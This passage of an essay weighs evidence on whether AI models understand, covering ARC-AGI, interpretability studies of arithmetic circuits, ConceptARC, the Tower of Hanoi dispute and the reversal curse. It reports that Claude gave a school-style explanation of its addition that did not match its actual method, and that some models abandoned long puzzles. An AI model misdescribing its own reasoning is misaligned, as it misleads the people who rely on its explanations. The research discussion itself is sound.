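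These results refute the claim that AI systems can't learn the rules of an unfamiliar game. They also weaken the argument that such systems succeed only by using far more experience than people do, because GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observed that the model turned the games' mechanics into logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning. However, a system can also get an ARC-type puzzle right by using a rule that the puzzle's designers did not intend.

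But actions within a game are only part of the experience that Chollet wanted to count. A model may have practised on thousands of similar games before the test. ARC Prize keeps some games secret, so no model can have memorised them, but other ARC-AGI-3 games are public, and developers can train on these or on imitations. People also have years of experience handling objects and often playing video games. Nobody has a good way to measure a person's earlier experience and a model's training on the same scale, so Chollet's full measure remains hard to apply.

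The competition entries give a clearer view of what a system learned during the test. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, that scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. It had no internet access, and Frieder did not train its weights on the test games, though the underlying model had trained on a great deal of other text. The system tested guesses about the rules in short runs of actions and kept files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. A better-controlled result comes from a model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, according to Faisal.

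ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas as well as the application of known ones.

### Can anyone lose the argument?

Critics of the transfer criterion can object that no result will settle whether a system understands. When a model passes, a sceptic can say that its training data must have covered that kind of problem, for instance by attributing GPT-6 Astra's success to all the video games described on the web. A defender can respond to a failure by saying that the test was too far from the training data to be fair, and can point out that nobody had taught the orbit model what a force is.

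The objection has a basis, because a set of examples does not determine which distribution it came from. Falls of one to three seconds on Earth could be a sample of "short falls on Earth" or of "falling objects". Under the second description, a fall on the Moon is a rare case from the same distribution. A claim that a model does or doesn't transfer is therefore incomplete unless it states how the test conditions differ from the training data.

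Testers can keep the argument from shifting by setting the terms before the test. They might write down that the model will train on falls of one to three seconds on Earth, that the test will cover falls of up to ten seconds, and that a pass means errors below 5%. The improved LOOK-UP then fails and EQUATION passes, however anyone later defines the distribution. This works only if both sides accept the terms, and a sceptic has little reason to accept them when the developer keeps the training data secret.

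Training from scratch answers the sceptic's half of the objection. If the orbit model had predicted forces correctly after a few examples, nobody could have attributed its success to reading about Newton. But such models are small, and their results may depend on details of design. Liu and colleagues got force-like representations from a transformer by changing how it received positions and how many it could use, so the original failure can't be generalised to all transformers, let alone to a commercial model with far more training.

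If a human baseline shows that people with no special practice can solve the shifted problems, a model's defender can't excuse its failure by saying the problems are unreasonably far from ordinary experience. Similarly, the oracle in the orbit study showed that the data were sufficient for a system given the masses, positions and velocities. But human success can't show that a problem was unfamiliar to the model. ARC-AGI-3's human baseline and secret games make a failure hard to excuse, but a sceptic could still attribute a success to training on many similar games. For a commercial model, only the developer can check the training data for this.

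## Looking at how the model reaches its answers

A sceptic who attributes GPT-6 Astra's success to practice on similar games is making a claim about how the model reaches its answers. The model's answers can make that claim less plausible, but the philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that answers alone can never settle it.

Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a table. A person can type only so many different things in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite, though enormous. In theory, a team could write a sensible reply for every point in all of them. The machine would find the conversation so far in its table and print the stored reply. It would talk as sensibly as the people who wrote the table, but it works like LOOK-UP, and most people would say it understands nothing. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in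 Large Language Models* points out that people who think language models only match statistical patterns are in effect treating them as real-world versions of Block's machine.

The novelty and transfer criteria make it hard to believe that any real system answers from such a table. If a conversation has 20 turns and a person could say any of 1,000 things at each, the table needs 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, rows, while the Earth has only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Someone would also have to fill in the rows, and nobody could have stored a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture before anyone had found one. Similarly, a table written for falls on Earth has no rows for falls on the Moon.

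None of this answers Block's objection in principle, because every test is finite and so some table would pass it. If a tester thinks of asking about the Moon, Block can imagine a table that already includes answers to those questions.

Even if nobody will ever meet such a table, as a defender of an ability-based account can reply, real models can mix stored answers, shortcuts and general procedures, and the mixture matters to people who rely on them. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling case. A score of 95% on a diagnosis benchmark doesn't tell her whether this case is one of those the model gets wrong. Its record on similar cases would help, but which cases are similar depends on what disease the patient has, which is what she is trying to find out. She needs to know about something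 inside the model that stays the same from one case to the next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for this by working out what the parts of a trained network do.

### A network that learned clock arithmetic

Their clearest success is with modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 110 + 5 gives 2. Queloz and Beckmann recount how Alethea Power and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on a large table of such sums. The network seemed only to memorise them until a researcher went on holiday, left the training running, and came back to find that accuracy on unseen sums had risen sharply.

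Freeborn repeated the experiment with his own small network. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and he trained the network on 60% of them. It soon got nearly all of these right but still did badly on the other 40%. After many more training steps, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose sharply to almost 100%. The training included a penalty on large weights, which favours simpler solutions. Without that penalty, such a network keeps memorising indefinitely.

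Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a network of this kind and found that it turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. The method is easier to follow on a 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30° and 12 o'clock counts as 0. To add 8 and 6, the network needs the cosine and sine of each angle, and combines them with two standard formulas:

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

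sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B

Here A is 8 × 30° = 240° and B is 6 × 30° = 180°. The cosines are −0.5 and −1, and the sines are −0.87 and 0. The formulas give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87 for the sum, so the angle is 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network never has to subtract 12, because 240° + 180° = 420°, which is the same point on the circle as 60°.

The network still has to turn the angle back into a number. It gives each candidate answer c a score equal to the cosine of the angle between c and the sum, which is highest when c is correct. On one circle, the neighbouring numbers score almost as well, so the network repeats the calculation on circles that turn at different speeds and adds the scores. The table shows the scores for 8 + 6 on the normal circle and on one where each hour is 150° instead of 30°.

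| Candidate answer | Normal circle | Circle at five times the speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 11 or 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 or 6 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| 9 or 7 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

On the normal circle, the right answer scores only 0.13 higher than its nearest rival, but on the two circles together it scores 1 higher. Modulo 113, the gap on the slowest circle is much smaller, because the neighbours of the right answer score 0.998.

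Freeborn found indirect evidence of a similar solution in his own network, though he did not trace the circuit. He broke down the network's scores for all 12,769 sums into waves of different frequencies. The scores were concentrated on a few frequencies, as one would expect if they depended only on the total of the two numbers, whereas memorised answers would be spread over many.

The network's correct answers to unseen sums had already shown that it wasn't just using a table, since guessing would get only one in 113 right. Knowing the method explains why the network succeeds on all the sums and shows where that success ends. The network has no way to receive the number 113, and Freeborn notes that nothing suggests a grasp of arithmetic beyond this one task.

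### One adder for months, weekdays and hours

A network trained only on modular addition might be a special case. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026, *Arithmetic in the Wild*) looked for similar mechanisms in Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model with 8 billion weights. They asked it questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Earlier research had found that such models represent the months as points on a circle, so one might expect the model to answer by moving halfway round the circle from August to February.

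Instead, Llama adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and only later converts 14 to February. It uses circles for the addition, but their periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers and not months. A sum n has the angle 360° × n/T on the circle with period T. On the circle with period 5, the numbers 4, 9, 14 and 19 are all at 288°. The circle with period 20 separates them, with 4 at 72°, 9 at 162°, 14 at 252° and 19 at 342°.

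A group of 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer's main processing block, performs this addition for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. The neurons form clusters, and each cluster computes the sum for one period.

To check that the model uses these numbers, Feucht and colleagues copied part of its internal activity from one question to another. When they copied it from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14. Such transfers produced the predicted number in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114, and never produced a month. The copied activity also distinguished 3 from 15, although both mean March. A circle of 12 months could not have done this, because 3 and 15 are the same point on it.

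The model correctly answered 82% of the month questions that added at most 12 months, compared with 92% for weekdays and 97% for hours. Most of its mistakes came when the answer passed the end of the cycle, as with two months after December. With larger numbers, such as twenty months after October, the model often gave the wrong month. But when the researchers copied its activity from these failed questions into an ordinary sum, it gave the right total for 63% of them (30 in this example), so it had added correctly but failed to convert the total to a month.

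These findings help with a weakness of consistency tests, which can't distinguish shared knowledge from separate tables with the same contents. Llama's answers about months and weekdays have a common source, at least for the addition. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes similar evidence across languages. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, researchers found a feature (a pattern of internal activity that stands for something) for the Golden Gate Bridge. It became active when the model received a picture of the bridge or text mentioning it in various languages, but other bridges activated it only weakly. When the researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, so the feature affected its answers.

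A shared feature for the bridge shows that a model can connect different wordings to one internal representation. The model still may not share every fact about the bridge between languages. GPT-3.5, for example, seems to have learned some facts separately in each language.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku, another 2024 model, adds two-digit numbers in a less orderly way. As Queloz and Beckmann describe it, one pathway uses stored associations between sums and their answers to estimate that 36 + 59 is near 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct. Neither pathway could find the answer alone, but together they give the exact answer as long as the estimate is off by less than 5.

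A tester can't tell from the answer 95 alone which method produced it. There are only 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, and the training data probably include most of their sums, so a tester who asked only for these sums could not even rule out memorisation.

Asking the model doesn't help either. When asked how it got 95, Claude described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry, and add the tens. But the model didn't use that method. This weakens the case for letting an explanation replace further questions, because the school method works for numbers of any length, while a collection of estimates may not.

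It is also unclear how much Llama and Claude differ. Freeborn, Queloz and Beckmann all cite a 2025 study by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, who concluded that language models, including Llama-3, do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", each of which works only for some numbers. Feucht and colleagues describe something more compact and general in a model from the same family, but their adder also consists of clusters that each do part of the addition.

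### Right answers from unintended rules

Outsiders can't inspect the internals of most commercial models, but they can ask a model for the rule behind each answer and check whether it is the right one. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI. Each puzzle is about a simple concept, such as inside and outside, and is meant to be easy for people. The paper distinguishes a system's performance (what it does on a given test) from its competence (what it is able to do).

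The three models, all from 2025, received the coloured grids as rows of digits, with a number for each colour. With access to programming tools, OpenAI's o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles, slightly more than the 73% that people solved. The researchers then classified the rules that had accompanied the right answers:

| Solver | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits the examples | Rule that doesn't fit the examples | Not classifiable |
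|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 7% of people's. One puzzle showed overlapping shapes and asked for the one at the bottom of the stack. Claude looked for the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This rule works for the puzzle's examples and all its test grids, but it would fail if the bottom shape filled the largest share of its rectangle. Another puzzle asked for the top and bottom objects to be removed. Gemini's rule sorted the objects by size and broke ties using the arbitrary number that stood for each colour.

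The human figure is less certain than it looks. If every unclassifiable human rule had missed the intended concept, the human share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, because some people gave no rule at all, and 91% of the rules the researchers could classify were the intended ones. People also saw the puzzles as pictures. Someone who saw only rows of digits might notice patterns in the numbers too, but nobody has tested this.

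With pictures as input, the scores instead understated how often the models found the intended rule. With programming tools, o3 produced the right grid for only 29.2% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. It often identified the rule but failed to read or draw the grid correctly.

Beger and colleagues treat the stated rules as a fair guide to how the models solved the puzzles, because more than 90% of the rules matched the grids the models produced. This match isn't conclusive, because a rule can give the same answer as a model without being the method the model used. Carrying the one, which is how Claude said it did the addition, also gives 95. The stated rules were also unstable. When the team ran a sample of the puzzles three times, a model's rule received the same classification in all three runs for only 54–56% of the puzzles.

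An unintended rule isn't necessarily a mistake, because a few examples always fit more than one rule. More test grids for each puzzle would reveal some of the rules that work only by luck. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, made 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. Qwen3.5-27B, the best open model they tested, got 63.5% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. If its mistakes had been independent, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of the puzzles, so it probably had the full rule for some puzzles and only part of it for many others.

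Some of the model's errors may have been slips in writing out a grid, since a single wrong cell counted as a failure. The researchers also did not test the leading commercial models, which are much better at ARC-type puzzles. But an experiment with a very small network supports the idea that the model had learned partial rules. The network solved all ten test grids on 2% of the puzzles when trained on three examples of each, and on 58% when trained on 24.

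Mondorf and colleagues also examined Qwen's internal representations of the puzzles. They measured how often puzzles that shared a label had representations closer to each other than to those of other puzzles, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. It happened up to 73% of the time for puzzles that used the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, and 65% for puzzles about the same concept, such as inside and outside. The model seems to group the puzzles more by operation than by the concept the designers had in mind. The researchers haven't shown that it uses these groupings to find its answers.

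### Many mechanisms in one model

Because of such findings, Queloz and Beckmann think it is a mistake to look for a model's understanding in a single place. In people, explaining a subject, applying it and spotting errors in it usually go together, but a language model contains many mechanisms that work in parallel, some much more reliable than others. These mechanisms can support, replace or override one another, and different combinations can do the same job. In one study, researchers searched GPT-2, a model from 2019, twenty times for a small set of connections that could perform a task without the rest. They found several sets with little overlap.

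Queloz and Beckmann therefore propose a definition that doesn't depend on any particular mechanism. A model understands what it is doing in a given case if its answer comes from "sound circuitry", meaning parts of the network that reflect how the subject works and would give reliable answers over a stated range of cases. This circuitry must exist in the model, become active in the case at hand, apply to it correctly, and control the answer. It may combine several rough methods, as it does when Claude adds numbers, as long as they are reliable together.

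This account limits what meeting any of the three criteria can establish. Queloz and Beckmann describe a version of GPT-2 that researchers trained to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. It did this reliably, but by using actors' names. When the researchers replaced an actor with one whose films tended to get the opposite verdict, the model often changed its answer. Such a model can classify new reviews correctly, and still do so after someone rewords everything except the names.

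Consistency across tasks is also harder to interpret. GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme. It then tried to rhyme "out" with "soft" in a poem, but when asked, correctly said the two words do not rhyme. The study that reported this called it an illusion of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann reply that something in the model must have produced the correct explanation and detected the error, even if it did not control the writing of the poem.

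Freeborn's account requires a system to predict without memorising, and he proposes two tests for this. The test of robustness changes features that shouldn't matter and checks that the prediction stays about the same, much like the consistency criterion. The test of compression asks whether the system has found a shorter description of the data than a complete list. In symbols,

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D),

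where L(D) is the length of the full list, L(H) is the length of the rule, and L(D | H) is the length of whatever the rule leaves unexplained.

In addition modulo 113, each answer takes 6.8 bits to store, so all 12,769 answers take about 87,000 bits. The rule "Add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more" gives every answer and has 64 characters, or about 500 bits.

In principle, the compression test can identify Block's machine, which no test of its answers could do. With enough rows, the machine's table would pass any test of robustness, but it would never be shorter than the list of conversations it contains. A shortcut, such as associating sports cars with speed, is very compact but not robust, because it fails when a mail truck overtakes a sports car. A system therefore has to pass tests of both compression and robustness.

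The length of the rule that a network has learned is hard to measure. Freeborn's network had roughly 400,000 weights, enough to store the whole table many times over, so he could not have detected compression by counting them and had to infer it from the pattern in the scores. This would be far harder for a large language model that deals with thousands of subjects.

According to Freeborn's "fractured understanding" hypothesis, deep learning systems often find real regularities but rarely organise them into a few general principles. While his network was still memorising, a right answer to one sum was no evidence that it would get others right, but it became evidence once the network used a single procedure for every sum. Freeborn thinks most systems are between these extremes, partly because a flexible network can fit its training data with a patchwork, which is often easier to find than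 a general rule.

Queloz and Beckmann object to the word "fractured" because it suggests that something has broken. They point out that several mechanisms can be more accurate together than separately, and that one can take over when another fails. Both descriptions could be true of the same model. Claude's two pathways are accurate together for two-digit sums, but that doesn't show that they would work for ten-digit numbers. We could check with a transfer test, and the result matters more to a user than whether the pathways count as fractured.

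### What evidence from inside a model can't establish

The account of Claude's addition is based on an approximate reconstruction of the model. A single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, so researchers train a second network to imitate the first using units that are easier to interpret. They then diagram which units activate which, leaving out most of the connections to keep the diagram readable. Each diagram covers only one question, and whatever the second network fails to reproduce goes into error terms that nobody can interpret.

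Researchers can check such a diagram by interfering with the model. Given the symptoms of a pregnant patient, Claude 3.5 Haiku suggested asking about visual disturbances. The diagram showed that the symptoms had activated a feature for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and that this feature had led to the suggestion. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits another possible diagnosis. This is good evidence that the model relied on the preeclampsia diagnosis for this patient, but not that it would do so for other patients.

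Most of the detailed findings also come from models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Queloz and Beckmann treat these findings as proof that such networks can form general procedures, and cite research suggesting that larger ones tend to generalise better. They acknowledge that a larger network may be better able to form a general procedure without actually forming one or relying on it.

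Finding information inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it. Freeborn illustrates the difference with an Othello network trained only on lists of moves. Researchers could read the state of each square from the network's internal activity with an error rate of about 2%. They then altered that activity to represent a different board, and the predicted moves changed to ones that were legal on the new board. This is much stronger evidence that the network was using the information.

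A model can also contain a good mechanism and still give wrong answers because other mechanisms override it. Queloz and Beckmann cite a study of language models that made mistakes when balancing brackets. Strengthening the reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to almost 100%.

Something similar may explain why the taxi-route model got lost on detours around Manhattan. Queloz and Beckmann report that they and their colleague André Freitas have since recovered an accurate street map from the model's internal activity. On ordinary journeys, the model tracked its position on this map correctly. On detours, or when the destination was twice as far away as in training, it marked its position too weakly. Other intersections then became active by mistake, and the model chose turns that didn't exist. If they are right, the model already has the map but needs a better way to track the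 taxi's position on it.

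## Reading a failed test

If the taxi-route model had an accurate map but still took wrong turns, those turns were poor evidence of what it had learned. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence from performance in such cases. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, and performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets that standard on a task. A student who panics in an exam can perform badly despite knowing the material, and one who cheats can perform well without knowing it.

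According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should respect this distinction. Research on grammar shows how a comparison can go wrong when it doesn't. In "The keys that the man by the doors holds are old", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", although two other nouns come between them. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people did better than language models on sentences with this kind of nesting. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the test sentences. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

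### What can get in the way

A model can fail a test because of how the task is set, even if it has the ability being tested. For example, asking a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is better English tests its ability to comment on grammar as well as its grammar. The tester can instead compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences, and models often do better on this measure. Unclear instructions and unfamiliar answer formats can also hide an ability.

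Too little computation can also cause a failure. A model that fails when it must answer at once may succeed if it can write out its reasoning first. In one experimental model, researchers could set the number of internal steps. The model had to fill in the blank in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars but needed larger jars because the "blank" were too big. With few steps it favoured "jars", and with more steps it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

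Another mechanism in the same model may also interfere with a sound procedure. The network that learned clock arithmetic had its general circuit before its scores on unseen sums rose. The scores stayed low at first because the answers it had memorised earlier were still interfering. Queloz and Beckmann describe a similar conflict in a model where researchers found a circuit that correctly judges whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The model is still less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are "institutions" than a valid argument that all apples are fruits, because other mechanisms respond to whether the statements are plausible.

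Millière and Rathkopf use the term "anthropocentric bias" for judging models by human standards without good reason. One form is to assume that every failure shows a lack of competence. Another is to dismiss a method because people wouldn't use it, as someone might dismiss Claude's way of adding 36 and 59. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes the related mistake of expecting near-perfect scores from a model while ignoring the errors people make on the same kind of test.

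People can also abuse the distinction by inventing an obstacle for every failure. Millière and Rathkopf therefore require that the obstacle actually lower performance and that it be conceptually independent of the ability in question. Having to comment on grammar meets both conditions, but having to count syllables doesn't excuse a model that writes bad haiku, because getting the syllables right is part of writing haiku.

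### Right definitions, wrong examples

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* reports how often models that had defined a concept correctly then failed to use it. They failed 40% of the time when they had to produce an example under constraints, and 40% of the time when they had to edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. They also misclassified 27.5% of examples. The paper gives this last rate as 0.55 because it uses a scale on which random guessing scores 1.

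The paper contrasts these failures with the consistent way people misunderstand concepts. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define haiku that way and make the same mistake in every haiku they write. A model that gives the right definition and then fails doesn't fit this pattern.

This argument depends on a comparison with humans, but the paper gives no human failure rate. It responds to the objection that the tasks may be too hard with examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept would not make. Rhyming "out" with "soft" is clearly one of these. But a student who can define a dominant strategy (one that is best whatever the other players do) might well fail to invent a game that has one and also meets several other conditions. Some of the 40% could be ordinary errors of this sort.

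A second experiment tested whether the models were consistent. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 2% of the time. Yet DeepSeek-R1 failed 39% of the production tasks and 52% of the editing tasks in the main benchmark. Perhaps it applied some concepts consistently but wrongly. Or perhaps the constraints in the benchmark tasks caused many of its failures, since the consistency test required only an example or a non-example.

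In a third experiment, models wrote new questions about topics they had got right, answered them, and marked their answers. One question asked how two people are related if the grandfather of one's father and the grandfather of the other's mother were brothers. The model correctly answered "third cousins" but then marked its answer wrong. The paper counts such cases as misunderstanding, on the grounds that a model that understood the concept would have marked the answer correctly. But a model could also make a one-off mistake in marking.

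Queloz and Beckmann object to inferring from these failures that the model's understanding is an "illusion". When GPT-4o wrote its bad rhyme, the circuitry for rhyming correctly may have been absent, inactive, wrongly applied or overridden. The poem would look the same in all four cases, but a developer would want to know which it was, because missing circuitry calls for more pre-training, while post-training may be enough to fix the other problems.

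The Potemkin paper's main conclusion, that a correct definition from these models was weak evidence that they would use the concept correctly, holds despite this objection, whatever the cause of the failures. The claim that their understanding was only an illusion is much less secure, because none of the three experiments distinguishes a model that lacks a procedure from one that has it but fails to use it.

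No one seems to have published a rerun of the benchmark on the leading models of 2026. Those models are much more capable than the seven in the study, which date from 2024 and early 2025, so the 40% failure rates are probably out of date.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the player moves the top n − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and moves the n − 1 back on top. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n discs take 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

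In the Apple study *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave this puzzle to models that write out long reasoning before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five discs. The models began to fail at seven or eight, and with more discs their accuracy fell to zero. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed reasoning that generalises beyond a certain complexity.

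*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus, blamed the design of the test. It argued that a long solution, at about 10 tokens per move, can exceed a model's output limit of 64,000 tokens, and that a single error makes a whole list of moves fail. The table shows how much each of these could matter. Its last two columns assume that every move has the same chance of being right.

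| Discs | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of a perfect list if 99% of moves are right | Chance if 99.9% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Almost 0 | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | Almost 0 | 0.03% |

Tower of Hanoi solutions with 13 or more discs exceed the models' output limit, so failures on them are not evidence about reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases from a revised version of the paper. But the solution for eight discs would use only about 4% of the limit, and *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) likewise found no cut-off answers with up to eight discs. Lawsen concedes that the models failed well before the limit and suggests that they stopped early without being cut off. In one replication, a model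 wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, measured how often this happens by separating failures in which a model abandoned the puzzle, saying it was too long, from failures in which it tried and got the moves wrong. Abandoned attempts made up 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66% of DeepSeek R1's, but only 11% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. So Lawsen's explanation fits some models much better than others.

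A model that gives up might have failed anyway. Igbinedion and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model on successful solutions without such complaints, which made the complaints about half as common. But the model still solved only two in 30 puzzles with seven discs, up from one.

The table also shows that a steady rate of small errors can look like a sudden collapse. If 99% of moves are right, the chance of a perfect list drops from 73% for five discs to 8% for eight. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, expected genuine reasoning to decline gradually with difficulty and pattern matching to collapse abruptly. But the table uses their own formula for compounding errors, so an abrupt collapse is consistent with either.

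Shojaee and colleagues replied that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when it always chose its most probable next word. This rules out random word choice as the main cause, but a model can also make errors without randomness. The position of the first error is better evidence. If every move had the same chance of error, the first error should come at about the same point regardless of the number of discs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 discs but failed before move 50 with 12, so its moves seem to have become less reliable in the larger puzzle.

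Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, which has 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran few trials. This suggests that the models knew the method but failed to carry it out. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are very well known and probably in the training data, so a model could produce a correct one from memory. A tester could avoid both the long list of moves and the risk of recall by inventing an extra rule and asking for a program that obeys it.

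The Apple study's River Crossing puzzle caused a more embarrassing dispute. Actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. Lawsen pointed out that the puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three have no solution, yet the study had scored the models as failing them. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these puzzles but replied that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards. A solution for three pairs takes only 11 moves, so output length can't explain failure there. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger versions of this puzzle are rare on the web, and therefore rare in the models' training data.

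In 2026, Utsho and colleagues still found sharp drops on a set of nine puzzles, including these two, with models such as Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro. Better models have since replaced both. Systems built around a model can already solve much longer puzzles. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes one, MAKER, that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, just over a million moves, without a mistake. It splits the work into single moves and votes on each. This result is strong evidence about the whole system, but a model that gets single moves right may still lose its place when it has to write the full list alone.

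### The reversal curse

Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* mentions a model that correctly named Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Lukas Berglund and colleagues named this problem the reversal curse in 2023, and found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. By itself, this gap is weak evidence that a model lacks understanding, because far more people write about Tom Cruise than about his mother, and many of his fans couldn't name her son either.

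Berglund and colleagues therefore also used invented facts. They fine-tuned models on sentences such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies" and then asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. The models failed, and the probability they assigned to the right name was no higher than for a random name. The answer format is unlikely to have caused this failure, because a model that had learned who the composer was but couldn't express the answer properly should have given the right name at least a slightly higher probability.

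When the sentence about Hawthorne is in the prompt, models can answer the reversed question, so they can evidently work out that if A is B, then B is A. But they can't get from the title to the composer using only what they learned in training. This makes sense because training a model to predict the next word of the sentence makes it better at producing the title after the name, but doesn't train it to produce the name after the title.

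The failure is therefore good evidence that training on a fact doesn't let a model use it in every question, but poor evidence that the model doesn't understand what a composer is. A developer can add the reversed sentence to the training data, but the model may then have learned two separate sentences.

Good figures for the leading models of 2026 are scarce. A chatbot that searches the web can often avoid the problem, because the search puts the sentence in its prompt. A model that writes out its reasoning can also guess some candidates and check each in the direction it knows. To find out whether the gap still exists, a tester has to turn off both search and written reasoning.

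### Finding the cause of a failure

A tester who suspects an obstacle should remove it and change nothing else. Suppose a model fails 40 of 100 tasks that ask for an example of a concept under constraints, but only 12 of 100 without the constraints. The constraints account for about 28 percentage points of the failure rate, with a margin of error of about 12 points, and the other 12 failures need a different explanation. Removing the obstacle must not give away the answer. For example, telling a model which words rhyme removes the difficulty of writing an ABAB poem, but it also removes most of what the task is meant to test.

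The next step is to give people the same task with the same limits, instructions, examples and number of attempts. For the Tower of Hanoi, that might mean writing out 255 moves without a board, with one slip counting as failure. Many people who understand the puzzle would fail. If people pass, the model's failure is stronger evidence that it doesn't understand, but not proof, because something trivial for people can be hard for a model, as counting letters in a shuffled alphabet may be.

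The errors are often the best clue to why a model failed. If a model writes ten haiku and the middle line has eight syllables every time, it probably has the wrong rule. If nine are correct and one has a line that is too long, it probably has the right rule and slipped. Asking the same question several times helps to distinguish a wrong rule from a slip, as does checking whether the model can find the mistake in its own answer.

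A failure counts against understanding when it continues after the tester removes the likely obstacles, when people who understand the subject don't fail the same way under the same limits, and when the errors follow a pattern that conflicts with how the subject works. Among the disputed cases, the River Crossing failures with three pairs come closest to meeting these conditions. The puzzle was short and solvable, and the prompt stated the rules. These failures count against the claim that those models could plan under unfamiliar constraints, though the study didn't test people on the same puzzles.

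A failure refutes some claims whatever its cause. Suppose a developer says that a model recommends safe drug doses in ordinary use, but in one case in a hundred a shortcut overrides the correct calculation. The developer's claim is wrong, even though the model may well have the competence to calculate every dose.

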